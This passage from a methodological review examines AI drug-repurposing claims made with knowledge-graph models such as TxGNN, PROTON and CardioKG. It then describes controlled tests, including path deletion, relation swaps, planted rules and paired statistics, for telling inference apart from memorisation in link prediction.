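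The model's AUROC was 97.4% on the 755 treatments it had trained on and 85.5% on treatments from another database, which were also already known but not in the training list. It was 70.0% on pairs in clinical trials, the closest of the three sets to a forecast. That figure may understate the model's ability, because trials also test many drugs that do not work, and a good model should rank those low.

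Himmelstein and colleagues checked the top 100 drugs for epilepsy against the medical literature. Of these, 77 suppress seizures, 15 cause them and 8 have no known effect on them. The 77 include most of the standard epilepsy drugs, 23 of which were already in the training list. The top 100 can include drugs that cause seizures because the graph's "binds" relation does not record whether a drug activates or blocks a protein, so two drugs with opposite effects can have identical paths to epilepsy.

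They also asked whether the method could have predicted that the antidepressant bupropion helps people stop smoking. The method ranked bupropion ninth for nicotine dependence, although the treatment list left out that use. But regulators approved bupropion for smoking in 1997, and the graph contains much from the following two decades of research, so the ranking does not show that anyone could have made the prediction before the approval. *Wikidata as a knowledge graph for the life sciences* reran the method on dated versions of Wikidata and found that its scores improved as the graph grew.

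*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) introduces TxGNN, a model for diseases that have no drug, which make up 92% of the 17,080 diseases in its graph. For such a disease, TxGNN finds others that share its genes, symptoms and environmental causes, and mixes an average of their vectors into the disease's own. It then scores every drug with DistMult's formula.

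On randomly hidden treatments, TxGNN was only slightly better than the best competing model, with an AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve) of 0.913 against 0.873. When Huang and colleagues removed all the drugs for each test disease from training, its lead grew to 19%. They also hid whole families of related diseases, because a model trained on the fact that a drug treats depression can easily predict that it treats obsessive–compulsive disorder. TxGNN still performed best for all nine families, by margins of 0.5% to 59.3%.

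Huang and colleagues then used the records of 1.27 million patients at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, to check whether doctors already prescribed the predicted drugs. For each disease, they took the drug that TxGNN ranked highest among those the graph did not link to the disease. They divided the odds of receiving that drug for patients with the disease by the odds for patients with other diseases. The logarithm of this ratio averaged 2.26 for the top predictions, compared with 1.09 for the average pair and 2.92 for approved treatments. If these are natural logarithms, the typical odds ratios are about 10, 3 and 19.

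This shows that many top predictions resemble what doctors already do, which makes them plausible. It does not show that the drugs work, because patients may take them for a symptom or for a second illness that often accompanies the first. It also makes the predictions less novel, since some doctors evidently had the idea already. For Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body, TxGNN ranked deferasirox first, and patients with the disease received it far more often than others did. But the published evidence that Huang and colleagues cite is that deferasirox removes iron.

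Huang and colleagues also looked at ten treatments approved after the graph's cut-off date. TxGNN placed two of them in its top 5%. Random ranking would place at least two there about 9% of the time.

Newer models have better reported scores on similar tests. HAMGNN had an AUROC of 0.98 on diseases absent from its training data, according to Saranya, Joseph and colleagues' *Generative AI in drug repurposing and biomarker discovery* (2026). Its suggestions for Alzheimer's disease and Long COVID were checked only on computers, so they remain plausible candidates. According to the University of Münster's *Network Medicine GPT* (2026), NetMedGPT tends to give high ranks to pairs in ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of trials, but these are links that somebody has already thought worth testing.

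### Predictions checked in 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies also test their predictions in the laboratory or in patient records. Noori, Polonuer and colleagues (2025), in *Graph AI generates neurological hypotheses validated in molecular, organoid, and clinical systems*, trained a network called PROTON on a graph of 7.4 million links about the human brain. Rjoob, McGurk and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision knowledge graph of cardiovascular disease*, built CardioKG, which adds measurements from heart scans to data from 18 databases. For comparison, the table also includes Co-Scientist, a set of cooperating language-model agents that search the literature instead of a graph. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*.

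| Prediction | Where tested | Tested | Held | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON: drugs that lower dementia risk | Patient records | 8 | 5 | Patients with the same illness who did not take the drug |
| PROTON: calcitriol for bipolar disorder | Brain tissue grown from patients' cells | 1 | 1, partly | Untreated tissue, and tissue from healthy people |
| CardioKG: methotrexate for heart failure | Two sets of patient records | 1 | 1 | Patients on two other arthritis drugs |
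| CardioKG: methotrexate for atrial fibrillation | Patient records | 1 | 0 | Patients on other arthritis drugs |
| Co-Scientist: leukaemia drugs, chosen with experts' guidance | Cell lines | 5 | 3 | A cell line without leukaemia |
| Co-Scientist: leukaemia drugs without earlier laboratory evidence | Cell lines | 3 | 1 | A cell line without leukaemia |

None of these results establishes a treatment, and they differ in how well they support even an association.

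Noori and colleagues took PROTON's top 60 or so drugs for dementia and kept the eight that were approved for another illness and had more than 1,000 users in a Boston hospital system. Aflibercept, an eye drug, had the largest effect. Its users developed dementia at 0.63 times the rate of other patients with the same eye disease. The ratio was 0.70 for the diabetes drug dapagliflozin, and 0.83, 0.89 and 0.96 for the blood-pressure drugs valsartan, spironolactone and metoprolol, respectively.

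The analysis adjusted only for age and sex. People who receive a new drug may be wealthier, healthier or better at keeping appointments, and doctors may hesitate to start demanding treatments in someone whose memory is failing. That could explain much of the result for aflibercept, which patients receive as repeated injections into the eye. Running the same analysis on drugs that PROTON ranked low would have been a useful control. If those drugs also seemed to protect against dementia, the result would be little evidence for PROTON's predictions. Observational studies had linked drugs similar to valsartan and dapagliflozin to lower dementia risk before 2025, so at least these two ideas were not new.

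CardioKG's test was better designed because it compared patients who had the same illnesses but took different drugs. CardioKG's top ten candidates for heart failure included methotrexate, an arthritis drug, which was the only one with enough users in the UK Biobank health study to test. Among patients with both heart failure and rheumatoid arthritis, Rjoob and colleagues compared 121 who took methotrexate with 60 who took one of two other arthritis drugs. The methotrexate group died at 0.65 times the rate of the others. In a set of American records, after patients were matched on their characteristics, the ratio was 0.71 for a combined outcome of death or severe symptoms.

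This is the best-supported association in the table because two sets of records agree, although the second estimate's confidence interval extends up to 0.99, barely short of no effect. Doctors also tend to avoid methotrexate in people with poor kidney function, who are more likely to die of heart failure, and matching may not remove all of that difference. The idea was already in print, since a registry analysis of 900,000 arthritis patients had found fewer cardiovascular events among people on methotrexate. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Ridker and colleagues gave low-dose methotrexate or a placebo to 4,786 people with coronary disease and found no reduction in heart attacks, strokes or related deaths. The trial did not test methotrexate as a treatment for heart failure, but it is a reason for caution about benefits that appear only in records.

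PROTON ranked calcitriol, the active form of vitamin D, 114th among candidate drugs for bipolar disorder. A language model and then human experts picked it from the top 200. Noori and colleagues applied it for a week to brain organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from the cells of five patients. They compared samples on 73 proteins that differed both between patients and healthy people and between treated and untreated tissue. Four of the five treated samples were closer to the healthy samples than to the untreated ones.

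The two comparisons share the same untreated samples, which weakens this result. If a protein were unusually high in those samples by chance, it would look abnormal next to the healthy tissue and would also seem to return to normal in the treated tissue. The experiment included lithium, the standard treatment, but no drug that PROTON ranked low. Earlier studies had already reported that vitamin D may improve mood in people with bipolar disorder.

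In its other tests, PROTON recovers existing results. After further training on 28 pesticides that an earlier study had linked to Parkinson's disease, it ranked 696 pesticides by risk. The researchers had held back four others from that study, which were already known to be toxic to patients' neurons. Of these four, PROTON ranked endosulfan 9th, two others 118th and 119th, and the last outside the top quarter. A random ranking would put at least three of the four in the top quarter about 5% of the time.

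### Adding a language model

Graph models produce long lists of candidates, which some researchers shorten with a language model. *Bridging the computational-experimental gap* pools the top Alzheimer's drug candidates from several graph models, then uses a language model to label each one positive, neutral or negative based on the literature. *DrugReX* builds its graph from published articles and uses GPT-4 to write a hypothesis for each candidate, with references to the sentences that support it. A researcher can check those sentences more easily than a vector score.

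This kind of filter can help a laboratory avoid obviously bad candidates, but it makes new discoveries less likely, because a drug gets a positive label only if someone has already published something encouraging about it. The language model may also have memorized trial results.

Co-Scientist's results show that the details of a test matter a great deal. Of its first five leukaemia drugs, binimetinib was the most striking, halving the viability of most of the leukaemia cell lines at about 2 nanomolar, a very low concentration. But an earlier phase II trial had found that it did little for patients whose leukaemia had returned and carried certain mutations, so Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier in the illness.

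KIRA6 came from the second group, for which Gottweis and colleagues asked for drugs that nobody had tested on leukaemia. It halved the viability of one leukaemia line at 10 nanomolar, while the control line, which was not leukaemia, required 180. Two of the other three leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so they were less sensitive than the control. KIRA6 blocks a protein that other researchers had already explored as a target in leukaemia. Many cancer drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish, so hit rates of 3 in 5 and 1 in 3 are hard to interpret without testing randomly chosen drugs in the same way.

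The prediction that comes closest to an unknown truth concerns how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between bacterial species. A research group had found the answer but not yet published it. Given a short description of the problem, Co-Scientist ranked the group's explanation first: the DNA travels in particles that use tails from different bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. This answer cannot have come from the unpublished paper, but Alqurainy and colleagues, from the same line of research, had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take their tails from bacteriophages. Co-Scientist therefore had to add only that tails from several kinds of phage would let them reach several species. Like Swanson's inference, this joined findings that were already public, but the group had already completed the experiments that confirmed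 it and had chosen the question knowing the answer.

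## Testing inference by changing the evidence

It can take years to confirm a prediction about an untested drug, but a researcher can find out much sooner whether a model inferred it from the graph. The tests in this section change the path that supports an answer, whereas BRINK deletes the answer and keeps the path. If a model ranks Torvel first for Lena because her parent Ivo lives there, changing Ivo's home to Ostby in the graph should change the model's answer to Ostby.

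### Four changes and their expected effects

1. Remove the supporting path, or one triple of it, such as (Ivo, lives_in, Torvel).
2. Remove equally many irrelevant triples, such as the home of somebody unrelated to Lena. This is a negative control, a change that should have no effect.
3. Alter the path so that a different answer follows, for example by moving Ivo to Ostby.
4. Build an invented graph that follows a known rule, and add a false regularity that holds in the training data only by accident. Then test cases in which the two disagree.

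| Change | If the model inferred the link | If it memorised the link | If it names the most popular town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the path | loses Torvel | keeps Torvel | keeps Torvel |
| Remove irrelevant triples | keeps Torvel | keeps Torvel | keeps Torvel |
| Move Ivo to Ostby | switches to Ostby | keeps Torvel | keeps Torvel |
| Planted rule against false regularity | follows the rule | has nothing to recall | follows the regularity |

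A model that picks the nearest town would pass the first three tests without using any relation. Deleting Ivo's address moves Torvel further from Lena, and giving him a new address brings Ostby closer. If the graph also states that Ivo was born in Ostby, the researcher can detect such a model by swapping the two relations, so that Ivo lives in Ostby and was born in Torvel. Both towns stay two links from Lena and every entity keeps its degree, so the swap should change a model's answer only if the model distinguishes lives_in from born_in.

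How to change the evidence depends on the model. NBFNet and ULTRA take the graph as input at inference, so the researcher can edit it directly, whereas an embedding model must be retrained on the edited graph. For a language model, the researcher can edit facts in the prompt but cannot reliably erase learned facts from the weights.

### Which triples an embedding model depends on

In *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025) define a necessary explanation as the smallest set of training triples whose removal, followed by retraining, worsens a prediction's rank the most. Trying every set is impossible, so programs estimate which triples matter. Lonardi and colleagues trained ComplEx on FB15k-237 and picked 50 random test triples that the model ranked first. They then compared programs that choose triples to delete, retraining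 the model after each deletion.

| Program | Average number of triples deleted | Predictions still ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 72% |
| Kelpie, limited to one triple | 1 | 78% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 80% |
| AnyBURL's explainer | 1 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 96% |

After the deletions chosen by Kelpie, the most effective program, 36 of the 50 predictions still ranked first. The model may have had other evidence for them or relied on a shortcut, or Kelpie may have chosen the wrong triples. The experiment had no random deletions for comparison, but CRIAGE's deletions provide a partial one. Only two predictions lost first place after them, so retraining alone probably explains few of the 14 that did so after Kelpie's.

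The opposite test checks whether a set of triples is sufficient for the prediction. Training an embedding model on one path alone would not produce meaningful vectors, so Kelpie copies the triples to other entities and checks whether the prediction carries over. For example, it could make Ivo the parent of ten other people and check whether Torvel rises in their rankings. Kelpie copies only triples that contain the original entity, so it cannot test the path as a whole.

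The effect of deleting one triple also depends on how much other evidence there is. *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (2021) reports that removing a single neighbouring triple significantly damages predictions on WN18RR, and attributes this to the graph's sparseness. The average entity appears in about 4.5 triples in WN18RR, compared with 43 in FB15k-237.

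### Retraining changes answers too

Retraining an embedding model can change its answers even if the graph stays the same. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, trained seven models five times each on three datasets, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. RotatE's MRR on FB15k-237 was 0.288 with a standard deviation of 0.001, yet two runs shared on average 4.3 of their top ten answers per query. For most combinations of model and dataset, two runs gave different top answers to about 40% of queries or more. TransE was steadier, with 80 to 100% agreement. Training on a different type of graphics processor changed the answers about as much as a new seed did.

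If a researcher deletes a path, retrains once and sees the answer change, the change may be noise from retraining. The control is to retrain several times on the unedited graph and count how often the answer changes. CRIAGE's result suggests that correct answers ranked first may be more stable than the average prediction, but this has to be measured for each model.

### Mind the Margins

Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind The Margins*, measured how much different kinds of training triples matter to a model's overall score. They ran 5,082 experiments with six embedding models on seven datasets:

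1. They trained each model on the full graph.
2. For every training triple they calculated a margin, which is the triple's score minus the score that only the top 1% of other tails reach for the same head and relation. If 99% of the other candidates for (Ivo, lives_in, ?) score below 3 and Torvel scores 5, the margin is 2.
3. They sorted the triples by margin and chose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10% of the training set from one of five regions of the list, from lowest to highest. As a control, they chose the same number at random.
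4. They deleted the chosen triples, retrained the model and compared its MRR with the original.

With 10% of triples deleted, the most harmful selection lowered MRR by 10 to 25% in 38 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset. That selection usually came from the middle of the ranking by score. Memariani and colleagues suggest that the model has barely learned the lowest-scoring triples, while the highest-scoring ones have support from other triples. The pattern was similar when they chose triples using other models' scores, so it does not depend on one scoring formula.

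Random deletion was rarely the most harmful of the six choices, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If all six were equally harmful, random deletion would still be the most harmful only about one time in six. The published tables give only the most harmful choice for each case, and a better comparison would show how much MRR fell after random deletion in every case. Some results also look unstable. For the model Keci on FB15k-237, the worst drop was 12.3% with 8% of triples deleted and 60.9% with 10% deleted, and each configuration was run only once.

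Memariani and colleagues also added triples that the graph lacked. Adding candidates that the model already scored highly often helped, and raised DistMult's MRR on CoDEx-S by 11.4%. Adding low-scoring candidates usually caused the most harm. The helpful additions may include true links, though nobody checked them.

These experiments show that a model depends on some triples much more than on others, but not whether it inferred any particular link, because the deleted triples were not chosen as the paths that support the test answers. Testing that would require deleting those paths and comparing the predictions for the test answers one by one.

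### Altering facts

Altering a fact can lead a model to a new answer, whereas deleting one can only make it lose an answer. *Counterfactual Reasoning with Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) describes how to create tests that alter facts, using learned rules. Suppose the rule is that people who live in a town also live in the town's country. The program takes (Ivo, lives_in, Torvel), finds another town, Ostby, whose country is in the graph, and creates the hypothetical triple (Ivo, lives_in, Ostby). The model should then infer that Ivo lives in Ostby's country. The test also checks facts that the change should not affect, because a model could learn the new fact and forget others.

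Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave language models a premise and then asked a yes-or-no question about whether one thing causes another. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model knows | Heavy rain causes floods. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
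| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | about 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause floods? | high, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

Training GPT-4o further on 160 examples raised its accuracy on new premises to about 90%, but barely helped with contradictory ones. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models tend to fall back on stored knowledge. Part of the failure may come from the questions, though. Too much rain can kill a cactus directly, even in a world where rain makes deserts expand, so "no" is a defensible answer to the third question. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

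Yamin and colleagues also trained small transformers on invented graphs, where such outside knowledge cannot interfere. Each question came with a changed fact that affected the first step, the second step or neither. The third case is needed to detect a model that just copies the premise. If the premise is that Paris is in Italy, such a model will correctly place the Eiffel Tower in Italy. If the premise is that New York is in Canada, the same model will wrongly place the tower in Canada.

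*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark built from nonsense names such as "Kitylu", includes irrelevant facts that are harder to ignore because they describe the entity in the question. These facts lie on no path to the conclusion, so a model should give the same answer with or without them. In the example graph, Lena's eye colour would be such a fact.

### The same text with other names

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) changed all the facts in a text at once. The researchers took 100 Wikipedia introductions, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten versions of every text with invented names, dates and numbers. The replacements had to keep the text consistent. If an accident had 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers also had to add up. A model that reasons from the text should do equally well on the original and invented versions, while one that recalls the real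 answers should wrongly give them for the invented versions too.

All nine models tested did significantly worse on the invented texts when the correct answer had changed and the question required reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell by 7.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 10.2. But the models rarely gave the real-world answer, so direct recall does not explain most of the errors.

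The drop may not have much to do with reasoning either. GPT-OSS-20B also fell by 7.0 points on questions that only ask for a fact stated in the text. OLMo-3-7B-Think fell by 9.3 points on those questions and 8.1 on the reasoning questions. Unfamiliar names may make a text harder to follow. Without the fact questions as a control, one could mistake the drop for evidence that the models reason from memory.

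### Planting a rule and a false regularity

In an invented graph, the researcher decides which rules are true. For example, a training graph might have 20 towns and a rule that children always live in their parent's town. If its generator also happens to put 90% of bakers in Torvel, 90% of bakers' children live there too. A model that has learned "bakers' children live in Torvel" then predicts the right town for 90% of these children without using their parents' addresses.

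The test graph has new families and spreads the bakers evenly over the 20 towns. The rule about parents is still right every time, but the rule about bakers is now right only 5% of the time. A model's accuracy on bakers' children therefore shows which rule it learned. Testing on more families from the training distribution would not distinguish the rules, because both would do well.

Accidental regularities are often less obvious than this. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) studies logic problems in which a model must say whether a conclusion follows from given rules. In the original data, features such as the number of tokens and the shape of the problem were strongly correlated with the answer. The corrected version weakens these correlations by creating closely matched problems with opposite answers. It makes an unprovable problem provable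 by adding one rule that completes a proof and removing another rule with the same conclusion. This keeps the number of rules the same, so counting them no longer helps a model guess the answer.

A similar control can test whether a model relies on closeness. *Exploring the Limits of Few-Shot Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2021) uses two kinds of invented relation. Some follow only a logical pattern, such as symmetry or transitivity, and others depend only on which community two entities belong to. A model that does well on the community relations and badly on the logical ones is relying on closeness.

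If a system learns readable rules, researchers can also compare those rules with the planted ones. This check is stricter than measuring accuracy, because a wrong rule can produce correct answers. *RuDaS* (2019) provides datasets for this comparison.

### A worked test

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A researcher writes 400 questions about invented people and towns, each with a supporting path of two triples, and gives a language model the graph in its prompt. The model answers every question under four conditions:

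| Condition | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 288 | 72% |
| Supporting path removed | 36 | 9% |
| Irrelevant triples removed | 280 | 70% |
| No graph | 32 | 8% |

Removing the path lowers accuracy by 63 points. Removing the same number of irrelevant triples lowers it by 2, so the effect of the path itself is 63 − 2 = 61 points, or simply 70 − 9. If the 400 answers in one condition came from different questions than the 400 in the other, the standard error of this difference would be

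√(0.70 × 0.30/400 + 0.09 × 0.91/400) = 0.027

and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, would run from 55.7 to 66.3 points.

But the model answered the same questions in both conditions, so the researcher can compare each answer with its own counterpart. Suppose the results are:

| | Path removed: right | Path removed: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant triples removed: right | 30 | 250 |
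| Irrelevant triples removed: wrong | 6 | 114 |

Only the 250 and the 6 contribute to the difference, which is (250 − 6)/400 = 61 points. With b = 250, c = 6 and n = 400, the paired standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(256 − 148.8) / 400 = 0.026

This gives an interval of 55.9 to 66.1, hardly narrower than before. Pairing helps little here because removing the path changes most of the answers.

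Pairing the results by question helps much more with small differences, such as the 2 points between the full graph and the graph without irrelevant triples. The unpaired interval runs from −4.3 to 8.3, so deleting irrelevant triples might lower accuracy by as much as 8 points. If 274 questions were right in both conditions, 14 only with the full graph and 6 only after the deletion, the paired interval would be −0.2 to 4.2, about a third as wide. Pairing narrows the interval because it removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard in every condition.

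In the paired data, 250 of the 280 correct answers (89%) were also no longer correct once the path was removed. The researcher can read the other 30 individually to look for another path or a lucky guess. Accuracy without the path is close to accuracy without any graph, so the rest of the graph hardly helped. Because the names are invented, the 8% is unlikely to come from memory and probably comes from guessing among the possible towns.

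These intervals assume that the questions are independent. If the 400 questions come from 40 invented graphs, one confusing graph can lead to ten wrong answers. A correlation of 0.1 between questions about the same graph makes the variance 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large and widens the interval around 61 points from about ±5 to ±7. Tighidet and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole documents with all their questions instead of single questions.

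The four conditions make memory and popularity unlikely explanations, but a model that always names the nearest town could produce the same figures. To rule that out, the researcher has to add the condition that swaps lives_in and born_in. A model that infers the answer should switch to the other town, while one that names the nearest town should show no consistent change. The model also failed on 112 questions with the full graph, so even passing this test would show only that it can infer such links, not that it does so reliably.

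### Objections

Several paths may support the same answer. If Lena's other parent also lives in Torvel, a model can still correctly infer her home after Ivo's address is deleted. An unchanged answer therefore does not prove that the model memorized it or used a shortcut. A tester can instead find every path that a rule learner considers relevant and delete them one at a time. Accuracy should fall as the paths disappear if the model relies on them. But this can remove a large part of a dense graph, so an invented graph with exactly one path per answer gives a clearer result.

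A deletion also changes degrees. If Torvel appears in only three triples, deleting one removes a third of what the graph records about it, which could worsen the predictions of a model that relies on popularity. The irrelevant triples should therefore have the same relation as the deleted ones and belong to entities of similar degree. They should also lie equally far from the entity in the question. Swapping relations avoids the problem because it leaves all degrees unchanged. Shuffling the whole graph while preserving degrees shows how much degree alone can explain.

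Large deletions can also leave a graph unlike any the model was trained on. In *RAW-Explainer*, Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah (2025) removed growing shares of random links from four graphs and compared two versions of NBFNet, one trained on the full graph and the other on graphs with missing links. The two did about equally well on full graphs, but the second lost less accuracy as links were removed. Most random links are irrelevant to any given question, so part of the first model's loss must come from the graph being sparser than the one it was trained on. Training on graphs with missing links, and deleting only a few triples per question, reduces this effect.

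Finally, invented graphs may not resemble real ones. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) describes a generator that limits which relations each entity can have, as in real graphs, and compares the resulting degrees with those of a real graph. But the generator adds every link that its rules imply, so the rules have no exceptions. A model that handles such rules perfectly may still fail when children live in their parent's town only nine times in ten. Researchers can add exceptions to an invented graph, or repeat the test on a real graph with the names replaced, which keeps its gaps and irregularities. A time split does not replace either test, because it shows whether a prediction later entered the graph, not what evidence produced it.

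| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model memorised the answer | Ask without the graph, and use invented names |
| It names a popular answer | Alter the path so that a less popular answer follows |
| It names the nearest candidate | Swap two relations so that all distances stay the same |
| Any deletion of this size would hurt | Delete equally many irrelevant triples of similar degree |
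| Retraining changed the answer | Retrain on the unedited graph with several seeds |
| Another path supports the answer | Delete all known paths, or build a graph with only one |
| It learned a false regularity | Test cases where the rule and the regularity disagree |
| The result holds only in invented graphs | Repeat the test on a real graph with replaced names |
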